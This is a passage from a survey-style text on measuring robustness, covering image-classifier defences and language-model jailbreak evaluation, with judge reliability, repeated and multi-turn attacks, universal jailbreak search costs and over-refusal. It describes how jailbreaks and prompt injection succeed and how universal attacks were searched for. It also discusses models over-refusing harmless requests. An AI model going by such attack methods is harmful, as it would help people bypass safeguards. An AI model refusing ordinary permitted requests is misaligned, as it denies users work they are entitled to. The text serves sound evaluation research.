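Feinman's detector adds little to either of the others, because it misses more than 90% of the images that evade them. The table also shows that replay can mislead. Gong's detector appears to catch 79% of the images made to evade Feinman's detector, but an attack aimed at Gong's detector evades it every time.

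He and colleagues conclude that combining weak defences does not significantly improve robustness, mainly because the image changes needed to fool the combined defences were still too small for people to notice. Their experiments cover three systems and about 100 images per dataset. The results are strong evidence against assuming that several weak defences will be strong together, but they do not rule out useful combinations of defences that each withstand an adaptive attack.

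### Defences against different threats

A deployed model may also need protection against theft or leaks of its training data, and these defences can interfere with robustness. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) tests 48 combinations of defences on pictures of clothing and faces. It first compares each defence with an undefended model, then compares the combinations with the single defences to see whether each defence still works when combined with another.

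The paper also uses earlier results by Szyller and Asokan as test cases. They found that training for robustness combined well with fingerprinting, which identifies a stolen copy of a model from its existing behaviour. The same training conflicted with watermarking, which adds a recognisable behaviour to the model or marks its training data. An evaluator who measured only robust accuracy would miss this conflict, because the watermark could fail while robust accuracy stayed the same. Each defence therefore needs its own test before and after it is combined with another.

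## What a defence costs in accuracy, training and running time

A defence can lower clean accuracy, lengthen training and slow down every prediction. Robust accuracy does not measure any of these effects, so two networks with the same robust accuracy may differ greatly in clean accuracy, training time or prediction speed.

### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed artificial data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 and has two kinds of feature:

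- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p (for example 95%) and −y otherwise
- d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean η × y and standard deviation 1

A single weak feature gives almost no information about y, but with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 × y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class. The mean becomes −0.03 × y, and a classifier that relies on the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. This attacker cannot reverse the sign of the strong feature, which is +1 or −1.

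The conflict comes from inputs whose strong and weak features disagree. About 5% of clean inputs are like this, and the weak features are nearly always right on them. After the attack, about 95% of inputs are like this, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, because the attacked weak features look exactly like those of the other class. If it trusts the strong feature on a fifth of these inputs, it loses 1 point of clean accuracy (a fifth of 5%) and gains 19 points of robust accuracy (a fifth of 95%). Tsipras and colleagues prove the general limit for a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ:

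robust accuracy ≤ δ × p ÷ (1 − p)

With p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data cannot raise these limits.

The theorem covers only one artificial distribution, and Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs behave differently. They found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. If all members of different classes are at least 2r apart, choosing the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. In their experiments, robustly trained networks did much better on training images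 than on test images, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods.

The rule in this reply needs every possible member of each class, but a network learns from a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on new images. Distances within a sample can also be misleading. In the artificial data above, two random inputs from different classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one weak feature, far more than the attacker's 0.06, yet the trade-off still exists. Yang and colleagues' measurements do show that attackers are not simply turning one known picture into another.

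### TRADES and its weight

Robust error has two parts: the inputs that a network already gets wrong, and those that it gets right until an attacker changes them. In the earlier ten-image example, these were 10% and 60% at a budget of 8/255. TRADES, an adversarial training method from 2019, gives each part its own term. For each training image, it minimises

L(x, y) + β × the largest KL(F(x), F(x + δ)) for any δ in Δ

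F(x) is the network's class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The second penalises any change in the probabilities under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. Training approximates the largest divergence with a many-step attack.

The weight β can change which of two networks has the lower total loss. Suppose that, with two classes, network A gives the correct class a probability of 80% on an image and 60% under attack, while network B gives it 65% and 60%. With β = 1, the total loss is 0.31 for A and 0.44 for B. With β = 6, it is 0.77 for A and 0.46 for B, so training would favour B, which is less confident on the original image but whose prediction changes less under attack.

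A larger β should therefore lower clean accuracy and raise robust accuracy, but only up to a point. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same transformer on CIFAR-10 with five values:

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.2% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
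| AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 | 71.2% | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.0% | 70.7% |

Raising the value from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and did not improve robustness. Earlier work had found 5 to be best for a WideResNet, so a value tuned on one network design can lower accuracy on another without making it more robust.

### How much clean accuracy defences lose

Measuring a defence's loss of accuracy requires comparison with an undefended network of the same design, which papers on robustness rarely include. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up the accuracies of undefended counterparts to 186 robust networks from RobustBench. Bunzel found a figure for exactly the same design for about half of them, and the table uses only those.

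| Data and budget | Matched networks | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |

These averages are approximate because the ordinary networks' accuracies come from other people's training runs. Some robust networks were also trained on more images than their ordinary counterparts, which makes the loss in accuracy look smaller than it would be with equal data.

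The averages also combine old and new methods. The next table covers one design, WideResNet-28-10, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The ordinary accuracy is from Bunzel and the other results are from Wu and colleagues' comparison.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean points lost | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | about 0% | – | – |
| Adversarial, 100 million synthetic images (2021) | 87.5% | 63.4% | 8.5 | 7.5 |
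| Adversarial, 1 million synthetic images (2022) | 88.1% | 61.5% | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial, 20 million synthetic images from a better generator (2023) | 92.4% | 67.3% | 3.6 | 18.9 |

The 2023 network is better on both measures than the one trained on five times as many images. The training runs differ in other ways too, but Wu and colleagues also ran a test in which they changed only the share of synthetic images. Raising that share from zero to 90% increased their transformer's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.2% to 94.4%, and its accuracy under 40-step PGD from 56.9% to 73.8%. Both rose by about 17 points, so a shortage of data had been limiting both accuracy and robustness. Other designs may gain less, because transformers need unusually large amounts of data.

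These results support Yang and colleagues' view that training methods cause much of the observed loss of accuracy. They don't rule out the kind of limit Tsipras and colleagues describe, which networks might reach only at higher accuracies.

### Counting the passes in training

Ordinary training runs each batch of images forward through the network once and backward once, then updates the weights. PGD adversarial training with K steps first needs K such forward-backward passes to build the attacked images, and then one more to update the weights:

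passes per update = K + 1

Adversarial training with a K-step attack needs K + 1 forward and backward passes for each batch, K to create the attacked images and one to update the weights. A ten-step attack therefore takes 11 times the work of ordinary training, and a single-step attack takes twice the work. TRADES needs slightly more than K + 1 passes because its update uses both the original and the attacked images.

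In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) timed 21 training methods on the same small network (ResNet-18), with 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. PGD training took 6,954 seconds, while plain FGSM, a single-step method, took 1,996 seconds and was about 3.5 times as fast. Plain FGSM reached 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but improved single-step methods came close to 50%.

PGD training alone reached 44.3%, and most of those improved fast methods beat it. Averaging the network's weights over the course of PGD training raised the figure to 50.5% and took only 1% longer. None of the fast methods beat this version of PGD on CIFAR-10.

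Network size and training length also matter for the most robust networks. Wu and colleagues' results show what each adds on CIFAR-10. The relative times below are calculated from their measured training speeds.

| Transformer | Passes through the data | Relative training time | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters | 2,000 | 1 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 302 million parameters | 2,000 | 3.3 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
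| 85 million parameters | 6,000 | 3 | 94.9% | 72.5% |
| 302 million parameters | 10,000 | 16 | 95.8% | 74.9% |

When the small network was trained for as long as the large one, it worked about as well. With that much training time, the small network is the better choice, because the extra training is done only once, whereas a larger network needs more computation for every prediction.

Some defences avoid adversarial training. Habibi and colleagues estimate that their network of coupled oscillators needed 4 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, 358 times fewer than the 2024 RobustBench record. Leaving out a ten-step attack would reduce the number of operations only by a factor of about 11, so most of the difference must have other causes, such as the size of the network and the amount of data. The oscillator network also has a lower clean accuracy than the record holder (86.8% against 93.7%). Its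 accuracy of 76.6% under AutoAttack overestimates its robustness, since adversarial examples made on an ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 70.6%.

### What fast training risks

Single-step training can fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy.

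*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the fixed size of the training attack. If every attacked image lies about 8/255 from its original, the network can lower its training loss by becoming correct at that distance while making errors closer to the original. One network that failed this way had high FGSM accuracy at 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the errors at these shorter distances.

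The training method SORA adjusts the size of the attack using an early warning signal that adds almost no computation. Training already computes one gradient to build the attacked image and another to update the weights, and the similarity between the two falls when the loss surface becomes distorted. In one run, the similarity began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD and FGSM visibly separated.

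A method that is stable on one dataset may fail on another. N-FGSM, which adds extra random noise before its single step, scored 47.8% on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's tests and varied little between runs. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.9% for N-FGSM and 35.5% for SORA. They searched for better settings for the older methods but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

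Repeated runs reveal some of this risk. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 tests, the ELLE method averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points over three runs. Searching for stable settings also uses up the time saved, because four FGSM runs take longer than one PGD run. Fast methods can also use a lot of memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, one needed 18.6 GB, while another, LIET, reached slightly higher robust accuracy with 4.6 GB.

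### The cost of each prediction

Adversarial training adds no computation at prediction time if the network's architecture stays the same. Other defences add some because they repeat the classification or process the image first. An ensemble of M networks needs M forward passes, and randomized smoothing needs one for every noisy copy of the image.

In *Keep It Real* (2025), an ordinary ResNet classified 100 images in 0.5 seconds. The ensemble and smoothing times below are estimates, calculated by multiplying that time by the number of passes. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) measured the purification times on a faster processor, an H100.

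| Defence | Work per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None, or adversarial training | 1 pass | 0.005 seconds |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 passes | about 0.025 seconds |
| Smoothing, 1,000 copies | 1,000 passes | about 5 seconds |
| Smoothing, 100,000 copies | 100,000 passes | about 8 minutes |
| NADD, a diffusion purifier | 29 diffusion steps, then 1 pass | 1.08 seconds |
| DiffPure | 100 diffusion steps, then 1 pass | 4.13 seconds |
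| Lee and Kim's purifier | 8 rounds of purification, then 1 pass | 46.98 seconds |

Smoothing needs the most noisy copies to certify a large radius. If the model assigns 90% of the copies to the same class, a hundred are enough to identify the most common class, but a 52% to 48% split takes several thousand. Copies and ensemble members can run in parallel on more processors for a faster answer, but diffusion steps have to run one after another.

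Purification time depends heavily on the settings. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that DiffPure took 5.5 seconds per ImageNet image at a low noise level and 17.1 seconds at three times that level. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) adds about 5 seconds per ImageNet image to existing purifiers, a thousand times as long as the ordinary ResNet took, though it calls its method lightweight. *DBLP* (2025) compresses the diffusion process and needs 0.2 seconds.

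The number of predictions determines whether training or running costs matter more:

total computation = training + number of predictions × computation per prediction

Purifying a million images on one processor takes 12.5 days at 1.08 seconds per image and about a year and a half at 46.98 seconds. A purifier lets its user keep an existing classifier without retraining it, but in a busy service purification soon takes more computing time than retraining would have.

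Defences that slow prediction do not necessarily make a network more robust. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255 with a purifier, and describe this as a record even when adversarial training is included. Bunzel's data from RobustBench include an adversarially trained network that reaches 62.12% without a purifier. That network uses MeanSparse, which inflated some CIFAR scores, but by a few points at most.

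### Comparing several costs at once

One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of defences that no other defence dominates. Pan and Yao plot training time against AutoAttack accuracy, and five of their 21 methods are on the CIFAR-10 frontier. The last column of the table below compares each method with the one above it.

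| Method | Training time | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy | Robust points gained per extra 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 s | 48.64% | 80.54% | – |
| FGSM-UAP | 2,552 s | 49.44% | 80.61% | 1.1 |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 49.99% | 80.68% | 10.3 |
| NU-AT | 2,937 s | 50.10% | 80.98% | 0.3 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 50.49% | 82.36% | 0.1 |

The gain per unit of added time depends on the baseline. LIET gains 10.3 points per 1,000 seconds over FGSM-UAP, which is high because LIET takes only 53 seconds longer. Compared with FGSM-RS-CS, it gains 1.7 points per 1,000 seconds. Small gains may also be noise, and LIET and NU-AT differ by less than the variation between runs. A report should therefore give the gain and the added time as well as their ratio.

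Adding clean accuracy as a third measure enlarges the frontier from five methods to ten. One of the new methods, GAT, is slower and slightly less robust than LIET but has a clean accuracy of 85.1%. Another, FGSM-CUAP, is on the frontier only because its clean accuracy is 0.08 points higher than LIET's, a difference much smaller than the variation between FGSM-CUAP's own runs.

All 21 methods produce a ResNet-18, so the resulting models take the same time to make a prediction. *Keep It Real* compares defences whose prediction times differ, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. It studies CRDR, a defence that compresses and restores each image before classification. The prediction time for adversarial training is assumed to be that of an ordinary ResNet.

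| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Time for 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 33.2% | 0.5 seconds |
| CRDR | 61.7% | 35.9% | 2 seconds |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 66.2% | 42.2% | over an hour |

None of the three defences is better than another on every measure. Compared with adversarial training, CRDR gains 1.8 points of robust accuracy per added second, and the purifier gains at most 0.0025. But the attack on CRDR had only ten steps, and a stronger one could easily remove its 2.7-point lead. Overestimating a defence's robustness also overstates its gain per added second.

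### The weights inside a single score

*Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks training methods by the unweighted mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. On Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, GAT scores 67.1 by this measure and PGD with weight averaging scores 66.4. If robust accuracy counts for 80% of the score instead of 50%, PGD leads by 56.9 to 56.3. Bunzel does not combine the two accuracies because any single number hides information about the trade-off.

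The weights have a practical meaning. If a share a of all inputs comes from attackers, then

expected accuracy = (1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × robust accuracy

The unweighted mean of clean and robust accuracy is the accuracy of a system in which half of all inputs are attacks. The 2023 WideResNet-28-10 lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy and gained 67.3 points of robust accuracy, so the defence increases the number of correct answers only if more than 5% of inputs are attacks. For the 2021 version, the threshold is 12%. Both thresholds apply when all errors are equally harmful. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the 2023 network is worth using once attacks exceed about 0.05% of inputs.

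A user who can't estimate these quantities can set a limit on one drawback and compare what each defence achieves within it. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) takes this approach with networks that recognise where a photograph was taken, and measures how often the best match is correct. On one network, when the loss of clean performance was limited to 5 points, the paper's own method reached a robust score of 47.3%, while no version of ordinary adversarial training stayed within the limit. With a limit of 10 points, ordinary adversarial training reached 21.7%. It overtook the new method only after losing 14.3 points and eventually reached 56.1%, so the better method depends on how much clean performance the user can give up.

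## Measuring the robustness of language models

A language model produces free text, so an evaluator cannot measure its robustness by counting wrong labels. Most tests use jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The evaluator sends the attacks, decides which responses are harmful, and reports an attack success rate. The range of permitted attacks and the criteria for success are both much harder to define than for images.

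### What changes when the output is text

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks and defences for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those for image classifiers. Their co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers.

For images, a perturbation budget ε keeps the attacked image close enough to the original that the correct label stays the same. A language model should withhold weapon instructions however someone words the request, so an attack has no original input to stay close to, and researchers usually allow any text. Without ε, they cannot plot a robustness curve and must measure the attacker's effort in other units, such as attempts, hours or dollars. Some limits are still necessary because, as Rando and colleagues point out, a model that repeats harmful text supplied by the user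 has not revealed a new weakness.

Studies define a successful attack differently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) told the people labelling responses to count partial help with warnings as harmful, even if the instructions would not work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, required specific guidance that someone could act on. The same vague answer could therefore count as a success in the first study but not in the second.

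Finding the worst case is also harder for language models than for image models. Gradient attacks outperform people on images, but they work less well on text, which is made of separate words and cannot change in tiny steps. Rando and colleagues write that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts, so there is no automatic suite equivalent to AutoAttack for images. Many important models also run only on their developers' servers, and nobody can repeat a test after a developer changes the model or the filters around it without notice.

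### Who decides whether an attack worked

Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so most evaluators use an automatic judge, either a classifier trained for the task or a general language model with written instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that people also called harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

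| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Every row covers the same responses, but the success rate ranges from 3% to 53%. The three general models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a larger judge might do much better.

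If t is the true success rate, a judge reports

reported rate = recall × t + false-positive rate × (1 − t)

The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses, so it would report a success rate of about 16% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which gives 44% here, close to the human figure. But precision depends on how common harmful responses are. If a defence cut the true rate to 3%, the classifier would report 18%, and multiplying by the earlier precision of 83.5% would give 15%, five times the true rate. Solving the formula above for t gives the correct 3%, as long as the classifier's error rates stay the same.

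Schwinn and colleagues found that these error rates vary with the attack, the model and the topic. They collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under several attacks, then tested four judges on a balanced sample of harmful and harmless responses. The judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. They sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer, so a majority vote does not reliably correct their errors.

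The coin-toss comparison applies to difficult cases. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that most judges recognise easily. Accuracy on all responses would be higher, but the flagged responses determine a reported success rate, so the finding is still a serious problem for published figures.

Judge errors also mean that attack tests on text, unlike those on images, do not give a firm bound. The judge may count a failed attack as a success or miss a successful one, so the measured success rate can be higher or lower than the true rate.

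A defence can miss the same harmful responses as the judge used to evaluate it. If it blocks every response that the judge would flag, the measured attack success rate will be zero, no matter how much harmful material gets through. Rando and colleagues warn that this overlap can give an output filter a nearly perfect score.

### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

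chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. A model that looks safe in a test with one attempt per request may therefore fail against someone who keeps trying.

The calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success, which is doubtful. The table shows three sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 2% on the first attempt.

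| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% for one request in ten, 0% for the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| 100% for one request in fifty, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Real data look more like a mixture than like the first row. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many others succeeded rarely or never in 100 attempts. Whenever the chance of success differs between requests, the formula with a single average p overestimates the share of requests that eventually succeed.

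Predicting the result of 1,000 attempts from the first 100 is also risky, because distributions that give similar results over the measured range can diverge beyond it. Researchers have fitted several different distributions to the chances that individual requests succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* had to add a separate group of requests that never succeeded, because a standard curve did not fit, while *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a differently shaped distribution.

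Attempts can also influence one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal may be more likely to succeed on later attempts. The provider may instead notice the pattern and close the account. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because submitting harmful material often led to account suspensions.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless responses. But if its errors were independent and an evaluator counted any flagged response as a success, 100 harmless responses would produce a false success about 90% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues observed this effect with an attack that samples many responses per request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest success rate before they corrected for judge errors and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several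 flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an extreme example of how the measured success rate can depend on the judge. Its experiment repeated requests without changing them. The success rate was 100% when the judge only looked for phrases typical of a refusal, 50% when a language model was the judge, and 42% in an informal manual review. In the same study, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, compare rates that do not measure the same thing.

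Reports of an attack's success rate should therefore state the number of attempts. In December, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If every attack had the same, independent chance of success, these figures would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attack. Someone who compared Nemotron's single-attack rate with another model's 15-attack rate could easily rank the two models in the wrong order. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself.

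### One message or a whole conversation

Many safety benchmarks score a model's reply to a single message, although real attackers can continue the conversation. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models with both single messages and longer conversations. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if customers believe that models are unsafe without these products.

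Each model received 2,006 single messages. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks across all the models, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table shows seven of the 15 results.

| Model | Success rate, single-turn | Success rate, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
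| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

The models rank very differently in the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest attack success rate of the 15 models in the single-turn test and the lowest in the multi-turn test. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same rate in the single-turn test, but in the multi-turn test attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. For eight of the models, the single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

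The falls for the Nova models need a different explanation from the rises. An attacker who may send several messages can also send just one, so if the requests and scoring were the same, the best multi-turn attacker could never do worse than the best single-turn attacker. Similarly, a larger perturbation budget can never raise true robust accuracy. The Nova results therefore suggest that the two tests used different material, or that the multi-turn attacker missed simple attacks that would have worked. These results are poor evidence that the models become safer as a conversation goes on.

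The way Conley and Chang count successes may contribute. They divide successes by attacks, and there were almost five attacks per conversation. If the first four fail and the fifth succeeds, the success rate for that conversation is 20%, even though the attacker got what they wanted. Attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the true margins of error are probably wider than those reported. For GPT-5.4, the usual formula gives a margin of about ±4 percentage points if all attacks are independent, and about ±9 if only conversations are.

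Conley and Chang analysed success labels from Cisco's existing test data without rechecking them. Cisco deliberately chose many difficult prompts, so the percentages do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The judge's error rates are not given, so a difference of a few points between two models means little. The largest gaps are harder to attribute to judge error. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by 55 points, and a judge would have to behave very differently in the two tests to cause that change by itself.

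On average, the success of a multi-turn attack depended less on its type than on the model attacked. Across all 15 models, each of the five types had an overall success rate between 20% and 30%. Within each type, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

### The cost of finding a reusable attack

A single harmful response may be due to chance, so Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on at least 75% of the requests in a dangerous field. They covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. FAR.AI published the results in July 2026.

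The team combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500. Testing them all on every request would have been too expensive, so each attack had to pass three stages in a given field:

1. It had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it had to succeed on at least 75% of the full set of 72.

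A response counted as a success only if automatic judges found that it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details listed in advance. An occasional false positive is unlikely to push an attack past a 75% threshold, whereas it could make an attack count as successful if any flagged response were enough.

| Model | Successful random attacks, of 1,000 | Successful expert attacks, of 500 | Cost per success, random search |
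|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is the money spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This does not work when the search finds none, so Timm and colleagues calculated a statistical lower limit. The $14,200 is that limit, not the amount they spent.

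If n attacks chosen at random from a collection all fail, then with 95% confidence no more than about 3/n of the attacks in the collection work, because a higher share would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 failures, the limit is 0.3%, so an attacker would expect to test at least 333 attacks before finding one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of each test gives the minimum expected cost of finding a working attack. The real cost could be far higher, and the collection may contain no working attack at all.

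The $14,200 is a lower bound only for an attacker who searches this collection at random, and a better search could cost less. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert found nothing on Claude or GPT either, but the test excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, although they cost more to run. All the prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

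The floor depends more on the size of the test than on the model. It is $14,200 for every model and field in which the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even the finite prices depend on the formula. For cyber threats on Grok, FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24. Timm and colleagues' more detailed formula gives $206 because it accounts for near-duplicates among the successful attacks and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. They varied the formula's settings and always got the same ranking of models. The claim of a more than hundredfold gap is less well supported, because it compares the simple average for Grok with a lower bound from the detailed formula. When the detailed formula is used for both, the median cost across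 fields on Grok is $164, and the gap is at least 87-fold.

Judge errors probably made the models look safer than they are. Timm and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of real successes. At that rate, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% needed to pass. In biology the judge missed a third of real successes, so even an attack that always worked would be expected to score only 67%. The miss rate may be lower for the best attacks, which tend to produce fuller answers, and the judge did pass ten biology attacks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

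For Claude and GPT, people checked 200 responses from earlier versions and found no real successes. This supports the low scores, but it also means nobody could measure how often the judge misses a success on those models.

Robustness can also be measured by how long an expert takes to break a model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. The institute eventually broke every system it tested. This measure reflects the skill and persistence that a random search leaves out, but the result depends on the team, and another might need half or twice as long.

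### Refusing harmless requests

Attack tests need a matching test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. One of Scale AI's older leaderboards, *Adversarial Robustness*, ranked models only by how many of 1,000 hostile prompts produced seriously harmful answers, so a model could have reached first place by refusing every request.

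Scale AI's *Fortress* addresses this by pairing each hostile prompt with a harmless one. Experts wrote more than 1,000 hostile prompts about weapons, political violence and terrorism, and financial and other crime. For each prompt, a panel of language models judges the response with a checklist written for that prompt. The benchmark then reports two scores:

- the average risk score, which measures how much potentially harmful content the model provides
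- the over-refusal score, which measures how often it refuses the harmless requests

The pairing helps distinguish a model that recognises dangerous requests from one that avoids the whole subject. If a new filter lowers the risk score by 20 points and over-refusal rises by only 1 point, the filter is probably separating dangerous requests from harmless ones well, but if over-refusal also rises by 20 points, it may just be blocking certain words. The public ranking still uses the risk score alone and shows over-refusal in brackets, so readers have to look at both numbers.

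Even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 come from attackers. A filter stops 95 of these attacks but wrongly refuses 0.5% of the harmless requests, which is about 5,000, or roughly 53 for every attack it stops. If the filter also adds 10% to the computation for each request, it uses as much computation as another 100,000 requests would. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how much damage the 95 attacks would have done.

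Cisco's comparison includes one safeguard-like setting that the evaluators could switch on and off, which makes Grok 4.1 Fast reason through a request before answering. With reasoning on, the success rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5% for multi-turn attacks and from 34.2% to 24.0% for single-turn attacks.

This is a large improvement under the same test, but Conley and Chang did not measure refusals of harmless requests or the extra computation that reasoning normally requires. Part of the improvement could come from a general tendency to refuse. To check this and measure the extra computation, an evaluator would have to run harmless requests like those in Fortress with reasoning on and off, and record the computation used each time. The input filters, output filters and internal monitors that Timm and colleagues recommend need a similar comparison. Adding several at once may improve security,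 but each can introduce its own mistaken refusals and running costs.

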